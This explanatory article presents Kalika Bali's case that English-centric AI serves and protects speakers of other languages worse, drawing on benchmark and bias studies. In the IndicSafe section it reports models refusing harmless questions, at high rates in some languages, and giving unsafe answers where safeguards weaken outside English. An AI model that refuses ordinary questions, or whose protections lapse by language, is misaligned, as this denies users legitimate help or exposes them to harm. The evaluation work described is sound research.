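# Kalika Bali on language inclusion as a question of AI safety and fairness

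## Who Kalika Bali is and what she argues

Kalika Bali is an Indian linguist who has worked for more than two decades on speech and language technology, mostly for languages that large technology companies long overlooked. She is a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India, according to her profile on the Microsoft Research website. In 2023, TIME named her to its first TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field, The American Bazaar reported. She argues that AI built mainly for English speakers serves everyone else worse and protects them less. She has written and spoken about the poorer service for years, but has said much less about protection, mostly in 2026.

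Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are programs that learn to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text. English dominates that text. A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data from which to build technology, however many people speak it. Labelled data consists of examples that a person has marked up, for instance by noting which words are verbs. Companies use training and filters as safeguards against harmful answers, and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. AI is English-centric when its data, safeguards and benchmarks are mostly in English and reflect the places English data comes from. People speak about 7,000 languages, and leading models effectively serve a small percentage of them, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*.

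### A linguist at Microsoft

Bali came to linguistics by accident. In Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview for a university course on language technology, she said that she took a chemistry degree and worked briefly in journalism, then picked up a prospectus for herself while collecting an application form for her sister. She specialised in phonetics, the study of speech sounds, went to York for doctoral studies and taught at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji. In Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2024), a podcast interview, she said that a Belgian speech company contacted her because it wanted to start working on Indian languages, and speech systems then needed people who knew how the sounds worked. She joined Microsoft Research around 2006.

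The technology has changed twice since she began. Engineers first wrote rules by hand for each language. Statistical systems replaced the rules, but people had to gather and label large collections of examples for them. With generative AI, a team can adapt an existing model with a much smaller dataset, which Bali finds exciting. She works on VeLLM, a project that adds tools for other languages and particular subjects on top of a GPT-style model. Its first application drafts lesson plans for Indian schoolteachers in under seven minutes.

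Colleagues once told Bali that working on marginalised languages would only marginalise her. When she proposed working on Hindi, India's largest language, she was told she might try German instead. Attitudes have since changed. In September 2026, sixty signatories, including frontier AI labs and governments, announced a goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

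Bali's employer, Microsoft, sells the kind of systems she criticises, including the AI assistant Copilot, and hopes to grow in India. In Rediff's *Microsoft India President On AI's Future And Investment In The Nation* (2026), Puneet Chandok, the president of Microsoft India and South Asia, spoke of large investments in the country's cloud and AI infrastructure and of India's importance as an AI market. Two months later he told a technology summit in Bengaluru that AI which works for India's diverse population will work for the world, according to Rediff's *Microsoft India President On Why AI Needs India* (2026). Bali says something similar. Better AI in Indian languages would be good for Microsoft's business, which is relevant when weighing her case.

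Bali's interest in language inclusion does not seem purely commercial, though. She was working on Indian languages before she joined the company. Her laboratory builds prototypes and has no mandate to build products, she told Stanford, although it counts its effect on the company as one of three measures of success, alongside scientific and social impact. She is also open about the commercial side. She tells people who regard technology for small languages as a "feel-good" exercise that it makes economic sense, because many of these languages have millions of speakers. Still, press reports of her 2026 remarks quote her on Western-developed models in general, and she does not name a company in any of the quotations.

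### The access argument

While Bali was working in Belgium and London, speech technology was arriving for English, French and German, mostly as a convenience. In India, she said on the Microsoft Research podcast, it was a matter of access, because many people do not read well enough to use a computer or phone in the usual way, "but they can talk".

Bali's argument compares what different users can do without the technology. An English speaker whose voice assistant fails can type the question or read a web page. Someone who reads with difficulty lacks these alternatives, and if they also speak a language that no speech system recognises, they can use the service only with help from someone who can read. A speech system in the right language is therefore a small convenience for the English speaker, but it makes the service usable for the other person. Bali concludes that language technology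 has a bigger use in India than in some richer places, and that developing it for English first and other languages later most benefits the people who need it least.

The right language for a user is often a mix. Many Indians code-mix, or use two or more languages within one sentence, and Bali says that by some estimates half the world talks this way. Early systems handled one language at a time. Running an English system next to a Hindi one did not solve the problem, because speakers also join the two languages inside a single word. "Chaloing", for example, puts an English ending on the Hindi for "walk". In 2024 Bali thought that newer models might handle code-mixing more easily. But not everyone wants a machine to code-mix. When her team tried out a chatbot that did, some users were delighted that it talked so naturally, and others thought a bot should speak properly.

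Language is only one of the barriers. Many Indian applications verify users by phone number, but Bali points out that some women have no mobile phone and others would not feel safe giving out their number. She also wants smaller models that work on cheap devices, because a model that runs only on powerful hardware is of little use in the places she has in mind.

Not every small language fits the argument. The clearest exception in Bali's own work is Idu Mishmi, which fewer than 15,000 people speak in Arunachal Pradesh, in north-east India. Most of them are also comfortable in English or Hindi and own smartphones. When they approached her team, they wanted the digital world to know that they and their language exist, not technology that would change their lives. They first asked for a phone dictionary, because primary schools are now allowed to teach in Idu Mishmi and teachers have almost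 no written material to use. A speech recogniser would not have helped. This is also a case for inclusion, but it is based on recognition and schooling rather than the needs of people who cannot read.

Bali also does not think anyone has a duty to keep speaking a small language. English brings jobs, and people want to learn it. She told Stanford that people who benefit from speaking a prestigious language cannot burden others with preserving a small one.

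### Gondi

She returns to the example of Gondi, a Dravidian language spoken in central India by about three million people, whose neighbours mostly speak Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi. Gondi has more speakers than Welsh, as she noted on the podcast, but has had very little of the material engineers use to build technology. She argues that communities usually lack digital resources because they are marginalised in other ways, economically and politically, and that having many speakers does not make up for this.

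The authorities provide information in Hindi about many government schemes and the laws on forest reserves. Families cannot apply for benefits they do not understand, and people who live by a forest need to know what the law lets them do there. Bali said that if the same information came in Gondi, its speakers would have "a real idea of what they can do". Schooling has the same problem. Books in Hindi are plentiful, but Bali says there are none in Gondi, and she asks how the next generation will learn the language.

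How much harm this does depends on how many Gondi speakers understand Hindi poorly, and she gave no figure for that. Those speakers miss the information, while speakers fluent in both languages lose convenience and perhaps some dignity. The example also shows that the AI model is rarely the whole problem, since a government could translate its own leaflets without AI. Language technology would make translation cheaper and could read the translated leaflets aloud to people who cannot read.

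Her team has tried something like this with Adivasi Radio, an application for Gondi speakers ("Adivasi" is a common name for India's indigenous peoples). The application needed text-to-speech software, which turns writing into speech, but none existed for Gondi, so the team adapted a Hindi system. Although the two languages belong to different families, "it worked for Gondi", she told Stanford. She did not say how well it worked or who had judged it.

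### From access to safety, 2020 to 2026

Sources give different dates and titles for the talk that brought Bali a wide audience. She gave *Can language technology help language communities?* (Bali, 2020) at a TEDx event at the Indian business school MICA, whose archive dates the talk 29 April 2020. TED's daily podcast released *The giant leaps in language technology -- and who's left behind* (Bali, 2021) on 12 April 2021, and Microsoft Research lists the video under 26 April. These are probably the same recording, since her Stanford interviewer still used the earlier title for the TED talk in 2022. In it, Bali says that speech technology supported just over a hundred languages, while thousands of others had no support and their speakers were missing out.

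In a Stanford interview on 23 May 2022, Bali raised two further worries. The first was that developers said their models covered a hundred or more languages, but test data existed for perhaps the top fifty, so "we don't even know how badly they're doing" until the models are in use. The second was that small communities were losing power over their own language technology. A small community in Finland or the Russian Arctic used to be able to build its own translation system with free tools and a little help. Large models cost far too much for that, so such a community must now wait for a big company or university to take an interest. Bali was still hopeful. She did not believe the people building these models wanted an unfair result, and she thought they might need to be more aware of their effects.

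In the podcast of 11 April 2024, Bali said that researchers' understanding of gender bias comes from "a very Western perspective" and from languages like English, and does not translate well to Indian languages. She also described what happens when a user asks an image generator to move the film *Frozen* to the Indian state of Kerala: the beaches and coconut trees are right, but the princess is still blonde and in a ball gown. This complaint differs from the one in the TED talk, because here the technology is available but its output reflects another culture. She called for regulation and a social consensus on how to use generative AI, and gave deepfakes as an example of something everybody already condemns.

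Bali took this argument further in a July 2025 appearance, though the only record is the host's summary. According to AI Ireland's *E204 'Multilingual Innovation and AI' with Microsoft's Kalika Bali*, she discussed the biases that westernised models might impose on other societies, and preferred gender-aware technology to technology that tries to be gender-neutral.

Bali explicitly linked inclusion to safety at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that safety, like inclusion, does not mean the same thing everywhere. On another panel, about women and work, she warned of "a great danger" to marginalised groups, according to Dhanam's *AI impact summit flags risks to women, minorities; experts call for safeguards* (2026). As of December 2026, no later public statement by her on safety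 is easy to find.

This sequence reflects a change in the technology rather than a change of mind. Access is still the centre of her work, and according to her profile, she has only recently started studying generative AI's effects on society. While a language had no speech system, there was little to say about how such a system might mistreat its speakers.

### The argument in outline

The argument here combines remarks Bali made years apart, since no single talk or interview contains all of it. Her comments on safety are general, so the mention of safeguards in the third claim states something she only implied.

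1. Companies train language models on digital text. English dominates that text, and most languages have very little of it.
2. Models therefore work worse in most languages, and this matters most to people who have no other way to get what the technology offers.
3. The people who build the models tend to take their own norms for universal ones. Their idea of harm, and the safeguards they design around it, can miss what hurts people elsewhere.
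4. For many languages the tests that would reveal these failures before release do not exist.
5. Developers should therefore collect data and design tests together with the communities concerned, as Bali and her colleagues try to do in a project named Samiksha, and should regard this as part of making AI safe for everybody.

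## How scarce data gives most languages weaker AI

A language model generally learns a language better from more text. Hult (2025) reported in *AI chatbots struggle to function beyond English*, from a conference where Bali spoke, that roughly half of all web content is in English. The shortage of text in most other languages tends to sustain itself. If a developer has only a little Yoruba text, the model will handle Yoruba badly, and people who try it will switch to English or give up. They will then produce few conversations and web pages in Yoruba, so the developer will have little new text for the next model.

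The best evidence is for the link between how much text a language has and how well AI works in it. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023), which Bali co-authored, compared the test scores of OpenAI's models in each language with the amount of text in that language in the training data of GPT-3, an earlier model. About 93% of that data was English. On four tests, the models scored higher in languages with more text. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo was 72.1% accurate in French and 67% accurate in Japanese at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and the training data contained about sixteen times as much French as Japanese. The link was not clear on every test, and the correlation does not prove that more text caused the higher scores.

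Speakers of these languages may also pay more for worse results. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge developers by the token. OpenAI's software split the average Tamil or Malayalam word into about ten tokens, so the same request cost much more than in English.

It is harder to show how much a lack of users matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists data from users who opted in among the model's training material, but it does not show how much this data adds for any one language.

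Developers' choices reinforce the pattern. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. English gained up to 50,000 new models in one year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four. Bali saw an earlier version of this inside the industry. She said on the Microsoft Research podcast that people at big technology companies could not imagine starting from nothing, because everyone working on English was building on data others had gathered years before.

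### Six classes of language

Bali helped measure the shortage before chatbots became common, in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The team sorted nearly 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets each had in two large research catalogues and by its number of Wikipedia pages, which they used to measure unlabelled text. They counted each dataset as one, whatever its size, because different tasks need very different amounts of data. They named the six resulting classes as if they were runners in a race.

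| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 88.17% |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion | 8.93% |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million | 0.76% |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion | 1.13% |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | 0.72% |
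| 5 | Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | 0.28% |

Bali's summary on the podcast, with five categories and five languages at the top, was slightly off.

The number of speakers does not explain how much data a language has. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalogued datasets to Somali's two.

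The classes also predict which languages gain from newer methods. By 2020, researchers could train a model on unlabelled text in many languages and then teach it a task with labelled examples in only a few. This greatly helped class 3 languages, which had plenty of web text but few labelled datasets, but did nothing for class 0 languages, which had almost no text of either kind. Joshi and colleagues feared that the new methods would leave the languages with the least data even further behind.

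Grammar may add to the problem. Of 1,139 grammatical categories in a large database, 549 occurred only in the three classes of languages with the least data, so a model trained mainly on richer languages gets few or no examples of them. Amharic has nine of these categories, while Arabic, a related language, has none. An earlier system for matching English sentences with their translations failed 60.71% of the time for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic. But Amharic also had little data, so its grammar may not be the cause.

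### What the 2023 tests found

*MEGA* tested generative models, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 16 datasets in 70 languages and compared them with older models trained for each task. On most tasks, the best older model performed better.

Urdu is the clearest example. GPT-3.5-Turbo was tested on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, so guessing would score about 33%. It scored 76.2% in English and 49.1% in Urdu. Machine-translating the Urdu into English first raised the score only to 54%. On a different task, choosing the right ending for a story in Burmese, GPT-4 scored 77.6%, and 93.2% after translation. This suggests that much of GPT-4's trouble was in reading Burmese rather than following the stories.

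*MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), which Bali also co-authored, extended the work to 22 datasets, 83 languages and models from Google, Meta and others. Larger models did better than smaller ones, especially in low-resource languages. Meta's Llama 2 scored zero on two tests in Indian languages, and no model did well in Quechua. The advantage of larger models complicates Bali's wish for small models that run on cheap devices, since the people with the cheapest devices often speak the languages that small models handle worst.

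Both teams suspected that models had seen many of the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. The *MEGA* team thought the true gap between English and other languages might therefore be wider than measured. That follows only if the leaked questions raised scores more in other languages than in English, and nobody checked whether they did.

### The gap in 2026

These results are now out of date. The most detailed recent figures by language come from February 2026, when Anthropic tested its own models and two competitors on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The middle group contains 14 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian.

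| Model | English | Middle group | Swahili | Yoruba | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 81.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.3 |

The gap with English has nearly closed for India's large languages. On MILU, an exam in English and ten Indian languages, all four models scored slightly higher in Hindi than in English, and their worst results were about five points below their English scores. In 2023, Tamil was one of the languages where GPT-3.5 gained most from translating everything into English first. Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.8% in Tamil and 91.7% in English.

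African languages are still well behind. Sonnet 4.6 scored 16 points lower in Igbo than in English, which means it got more than three times as many questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got about twice as many wrong. The choice of model therefore matters more in some languages than in others. In an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude models' Hindi scores ranged from 80.1% to 96.7% of their English scores, and their Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1% to 78.9%.

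Newer models do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, up from 90.1% for Opus 4.6. English is only one of the 42 languages, so nearly all of the rise must have come from the others. The average does not show whether scores in Igbo and Yoruba also rose.

Exam scores also overstate the models' ability somewhat, because choosing among given answers is easier than explaining something in good Igbo. Anthropic ran its newer models at their highest reasoning setting, and Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points lower with reasoning switched off, so people who use a quicker or cheaper setting will get worse answers.

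Evidence is limited beyond those 42 languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) covered up to 200, but gave each model only ten questions per task in each language. Ten questions are enough to notice that Swahili scores badly for a language with so many speakers, but too few to say much about a particular model in a particular language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards also lag in many languages.

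The narrowing scores are compatible with the finding by Occhini and colleagues that the divide between languages has been widening since 2020. They measured how much work developers put into each language, and a model's presence on Hugging Face does not show that it works. One large model can also serve dozens of languages without anyone building a separate model for each. Together, the findings weaken the idea of a simple vicious circle, because large models have improved even in languages that attract few developers, at least where some text exists. Nobody has shown the same for most of the 2,191 languages in class 0.

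### Code-mixing and the key lime pie

A company that lists Hindi and English as supported languages may still serve many Indians badly, because they mix the two when they speak. Bali describes this code-mixing as the language people use with siblings and friends, which may be why it is less common in published text than in conversation. Code-mixing also follows rules about where in a sentence speakers switch, so a model cannot learn it just by swapping words.

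Test results on code-mixing are few and inconsistent. In *MEGAVERSE*, Ahuja and colleagues asked models to judge the sentiment of tweets that mixed English and Spanish, two of the seven best-resourced languages. An older and much smaller model came first, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4, and Gemini Pro came last by a wide margin. So having plenty of data in each language does not guarantee that a model can handle the mix. However, the older model had an advantage because researchers had trained it for this kind of task, and every model did well on a different test that mixed English and Hindi. All these models are now old, and the 2026 exam results cover only one language at a time.

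A model can also fail when its language is perfect. At the Fortune conference in July 2025, Bali described an arithmetic problem in which John and Mary must divide a key lime pie into five parts. A model will translate it correctly, she said, but most people in India do not know what a pie is, let alone a key lime pie. An Indian child would have to work out what the object is before starting the arithmetic. Bali compared most models to "a Fulbright scholar who is interested in Asia", meaning a visiting academic on an American exchange grant who knows a great deal about the place but still sees it as an outsider.

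An exam would not detect this problem, because a model gets full marks for dividing the pie correctly in Hindi or for knowing the facts of Indian history. The high MILU scores are therefore compatible with her complaint, since she grants that the models "know a lot".

It is less clear whether the model has done anything wrong. A translator who turned the pie into a stack of rotis without asking would annoy some clients. Models can also adapt when asked. In 2024 Bali said that a model asked for an Indian version of *Little Red Riding Hood* did "a fantastic job" with the text, although the pictures did not match. The fault may lie in what models do by default, since a teacher who asks for a word problem in Hindi should not have to add that the children live in India. Bali's pie example does not show how often models get this wrong.

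### Karya and synthetic data

Bali's main remedy is to pay people to produce the missing data. Her colleague Vivek Seshadri started Karya, which she calls her favourite project, at Microsoft Research India to bring digital work to poor and rural people who had no access to it. Bali pointed out that these workers could supply the large amounts of data that language technology needed. Karya has since become an independent social enterprise. Its workers record or write data for a little over the minimum wage, according to Bali, and receive a royalty every time Karya sells a dataset they contributed to. Karya also offers them training, including on financial matters.

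Bali says that Karya collects data "in the most ethical way possible". The royalty is unusual and seems fair, because a dataset can keep earning money long after the work is done. But she gave no figures for wages or royalties. A little over the minimum wage is still a low wage, and the royalty's value depends on how often the data sells. Bali also still works with Karya, so her assessment is not independent.

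Paid collection is slow. Kasima Tharnpipitchai, who led development of the Thai model Typhoon, told the same conference that there were "no tricks" to finding good Thai sources and that native speakers had to go through large datasets by hand.

The obvious shortcut is to create synthetic data by having a machine translate some of the abundant English text into the language that needs more. Hult reported that Bali and Khalil Nooh, whose company is building a Malay model, are both exploring synthetic data. Nooh's company uses it to cover 16 Malaysian dialects, some of which barely appear online.

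Training on text translated from English could make a model more fluent, but the text would still be about the places and habits that English speakers write about. A model could learn to write excellent Gondi and still write about American subjects such as key lime pie. This approach also requires a system that can already translate into the language, and such systems are hardest to build for the languages with the least data. Synthetic data suits some problems better than others. Bali's group used it for code-mixing, where they already had text in both languages but needed sentences that mixed them. The group built tools that combine matching sentences from two languages into code-mixed sentences that follow the rules of mixing.

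### Do small languages pay?

Companies may reasonably ask why they should spend money on languages with few customers. Bali replies that many of these languages have millions of speakers, and that fifteen years earlier nobody thought Hindi was viable either.

Hindi is a weak precedent, because it has far more speakers than the languages in question. The 2020 classification suggests that the appeal to numbers works better for Class 1 languages, which average about 4.5 million speakers each and could be a market, than for Class 0 languages, which average fewer than half a million. Many Class 0 languages must be far smaller than that. Speakers also need money to spend, and Bali herself says that these communities are often poor.

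Still, the market does not seem to track speaker numbers very closely. Occhini and colleagues found that population explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. Several tiny Saami languages in Finland also do unusually well, which the team attributes to the European Union's support for minority languages. For the smallest languages, the better argument is probably that governments should pay for models, as they do for schools. Bali hopes that developers can now adapt a large model with a small dataset, which would make this cheaper, but someone would still have to pay for the dataset.

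### Whose data, and who decides

More data does not by itself give a community any say. A company could collect thousands of hours of speech, build a product nobody asked for and add one more language to its list. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for claims of wide coverage that hide poor service.

Bali largely agrees. With her former colleague Monojit Choudhury, she developed a four-step method: discover, design, develop and deploy. Researchers find out what people want before proposing anything, design it with them, then release early versions and fix what fails. Using this method, her team learned that Idu Mishmi speakers wanted a dictionary. The method is a good answer to the objection, but it takes time with every community, and there are thousands of languages. Karya's royalties give workers a share of the income, but not a vote on what data Karya collects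 or who may buy it.

Some knowledge perhaps should not be collected at all, as Bali said in 2025. She said that India is on the whole very positive about technology, but "there are things that you would not ask". A community may not want to share something with researchers even if everyone in the region knows it. Nooh named race, religion and royalty as the sensitive subjects in Malaysia, and some owners of Malay text have asked his company to remove it from the training data.

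Bali wants models to understand a culture from the inside, but insiders would rather not share some of what they know. Asking first helps only if people can refuse, and members of a community rarely all agree. Some may be happy to sell a recording that others think nobody should have made. Bali has not said publicly who should settle such disagreements. If a community refuses, developers would have to leave the model without that information, even though it would then score worse on a test of local knowledge.

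## Why she treats language and culture as a safety problem

Bali made her fullest public remarks on safety at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, in a session on inclusion and safety for communities. The only account of the session that is easy to find, in Outlook Business, gives a few quotations without the discussion around them. No recording or transcript seems to be public.

She said that neither inclusion nor safety means the same thing everywhere, so inclusion cannot "just be translated word-for-word". Her example was caste, the system of ranked hereditary groups that still shapes marriage, work and status in much of South Asia. Speaking as an Indian, she said that "race is not my primary social concern. Caste is", yet most Western-developed models capture little about it. She blamed this on the people who build the models, saying she assumed that they mostly come from similar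 backgrounds and often treat their own norms as universal.

She also said that building a system in one context and exporting it everywhere else unadapted is, in effect, colonialism. The word is stronger than her argument needs, since nobody forces most Indians to use a chatbot and India has its own model makers. But people who can reach a public service only through a chatbot have not chosen to use one. The need for adaptation also applies within India, where an app designed for people in Bengaluru may suit a village in Odisha no better than one designed in California.

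Bali called this "everybody's problem" and said that whatever developers build has to work for the entire world. She refused to call it a problem of the Global South, a loose name for the world's poorer countries, because she thinks the label makes those societies look exceptional.

Protection can fail in two ways. A safeguard may work in English but not in another language, so that a model refuses a harmful request in one and answers it in the other. Or developers may not test for a harm at all, in which case the model can fail in every language, including English. Translating the existing tests would help to find uneven safeguards but not missing harms, because the translated tests would have the same gaps as the originals. Bali's caste example is about a missing harm. In her published quotations from Delhi, she does not mention safeguards that fail in particular languages, and most of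 the evidence on those comes from other people.

### Safeguards that weaken outside English

One of the clearest comparisons with English comes from a 2024 test, now old, that scored models on how harmless their answers were. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reprinted the results in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025). ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English, 81.7 in Hindi and 62.6 in Bengali. Vicuna, an open model, fell from 94.0 in English to 18.4 in Bengali, but its average over ten languages was 69.3, which hides how poorly it did in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 dropped much less, from 89.7 to 78.1, so a large gap was not inevitable even then.

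The most detailed test for India came in March 2026. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and collected 60,000 answers. The prompts covered caste, religion, politics, health and other subjects, and 125 of the 500 were harmless questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is. GPT-4o labelled the answers in place of a person. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label for five of the models and for all ten together.

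| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 |
| All ten models | 50.5 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 12.4 |

The models both gave unsafe answers and refused harmless questions. Refusing is the right response to many of the harmful prompts, so the 18.4% includes correct refusals, but models also refused between 4% and 9% of the harmless questions. That rate was far higher for some models in particular languages, reaching 23.2% for Llama 4 in Telugu and 61.6% for Mistral 7B in Punjabi. Mistral also gave unsafe answers to almost half of all prompts, so its refusals in Punjabi probably reflect a failure to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones rather than overly strict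 safeguards.

In the study's best-known result, one model's answers received the same label in every language for only 12.8% of prompts. Eleven safe answers and one ambiguous one count as disagreement. A careful explanation in Hindi and a polite refusal in Tamil also count as disagreement, although both protect the user.

The judge's mistakes also push the 12.8% figure down. In a check of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge had labelled 8.25% safe when they were unsafe and 3.8% unsafe when they were harmless. If such mistakes fell at random, a model that behaved identically in all 12 languages would get 12 matching labels only about a fifth of the time. The study also gives each model a consistency score, ranging from 58.0% to 84.8%, but does not include the formula. The 12.8% is evidence that behaviour varies between languages, but it does not show that the remaining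 prompts, nearly nine in ten, put somebody at risk.

Some of the variation may come from poor language skills rather than weak safeguards. The judge was instructed to count factually wrong answers as unsafe, so a model that knows less in Odia looks more dangerous in Odia. Answers were also limited to 200 tokens, which often allows fewer words in Indian scripts than in English, and the judge marked at least one Kannada answer as ambiguous because it was incomplete. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to improve the model's Odia or its safety training, but it may not matter much to the user, since wrong medical advice does harm whatever its cause.

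The researchers wrote all the prompts in English, and native speakers then translated them, with instructions to keep the intent rather than the exact words. The writers knew the region and drew on Indian forums and rumours from messaging apps, so the content is still local. Starting from one version also makes the languages comparable, but it will miss an insult or a rumour that exists only in Tamil. The study used the English prompts as its reference, but its published tables give no scores for English, so it is better evidence of unevenness among Indian languages than of a gap between them and English.

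A government test suggests the opposite. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave five open models harmful prompts from a set in English and four Indian languages, and the models refused them all. But each model received only five prompts, and a model that wrongly answered one prompt in five would still refuse five in a row about a third of the time. The ministry calls the results preliminary. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be more consistent.

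Researchers have also paid little attention to the problem. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned safety in their abstracts, drawn from the conferences and workshops of the main scholarly association for language technology, and dropped 28% as off-topic. There were five more English-only papers than all others in 2020, and 83 more in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many papers as English. Just over half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. This is decent indirect evidence for Bali's assumption that people in the field mistake their own norms for universal ones.

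The survey counts papers, so it could miss tests that companies run in many languages but don't publish. Companies' public reports are not very reassuring, though. Of 24 top-ranked models with such reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

### Harms missing from the tests

Bali's own research deals more with harms that existing tests miss. She was one of the researchers on *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), which tried to build a collection of gender-biased Hindi sentences that developers could use to detect bias. The team first used software to translate 100 biased sentences from an English collection and 100 from a Chinese one. One team member then checked which were still biased in Hindi and made sense in India. Only 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones passed.

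This comes close to a direct test of Bali's remark about word-for-word translation, but culture explains only part of the loss, because the software also wrote stiff, formal Hindi. It translated "wife" as *grihani*, for instance, when the team expected the everyday word *bahu*. The team also had a GPT model write 1,800 biased sentences in English, and rejected only about 8% as nonsensical in an Indian setting. The rest were usable, though repetitive and short on Indian detail. Much gender bias seems to be common to both cultures, and the part specific to India goes missing.

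Hada and colleagues then asked women directly, at a workshop in Lucknow, in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. They found that Hindi has no exact word for "bias", and that the usual words mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion. The 14 participants made up stories about two frogs, and called the female frog "afraid" and "weak" and the male one "brave" and "curious". An American reader would recognise those stereotypes, but the workshop also produced more than 80 sentences that a translated test would not contain, showing how people express bias in the women's own language.

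Caste bias is a clearer example of a harm that a bias test can miss. *Inspect India Evals* points out that a widely used English test for social bias covers nine categories, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. A model could get a perfect score on it and still produce contemptuous text about Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order.

Bali is the last of six authors on *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025). The study had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the caste and religion of the people in them with census data. In birth stories, the socially dominant castes exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and by 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were over-represented in all four states. Asking for "another" or "a different"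 story sometimes reduced the caste bias and sometimes overcorrected it, but hardly affected the dominance of Hindus in three of the states.

The team suspects a winner-take-all effect. A model tends to produce the most likely continuation, so if 60% of the weddings in its training text were upper-caste, nearly all the weddings it writes about might be too. The researchers could not see the training data, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, collecting more text about Dalits or Muslims will not be enough to correct the imbalance, which limits what projects like Karya can achieve.

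These results do not quite match what Bali said in Delhi. The team wrote its prompts in English, so better Hindi would not have solved the problem. GPT-4 Turbo also named real castes and matched them to the right states, though 18.2% of the caste names it gave for Odisha were invented. Its main fault was to reproduce a caste hierarchy, which it could have learned from Indian writers as easily as from Western ones. A model built in India might well do the same. In the ministry's small test, the Indian model Sarvam-M gave unbiased answers to three of five questions about social bias, and Google's Gemma 2 gave unbiased answers to all five. Five questions are far too few to rank the models, but the result gives no sign that Indian models are fairer.

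It is also debatable how much harm a story does. People don't lose jobs because a chatbot writes mostly about upper-caste brides, and there is no obvious reason fiction must match the census. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) studied situations with more at stake in *FairI Tales*, which Bali did not work on. With the help of sociologists, they prepared 20,000 scenarios and tested 14 models on 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes. In one scenario, the model plays a member of a scholarship board and must say which of two candidates is more likely to win, knowing little about them except their community. The models consistently associated marginalised groups such as Dalits more with bad outcomes than with good ones, and asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce this bias.

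A forced choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a sensible person would decline to choose. But an employer who asks a model to shortlist candidates also forces a choice. Caste bias could affect such decisions outside India too. Seth and colleagues cite a Californian case against the technology company Cisco as an example of caste discrimination abroad. This gives some support to Bali's claim that the problem is everybody's.

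### When the safeguard itself does harm

Some harms come from the design of the service around a model rather than from the model's answers. Bali told Microsoft Research about an example she had heard from someone she knows, in which applications verify users by phone number. Verification is a safeguard against impostors, but doing it by phone number can exclude or endanger women.

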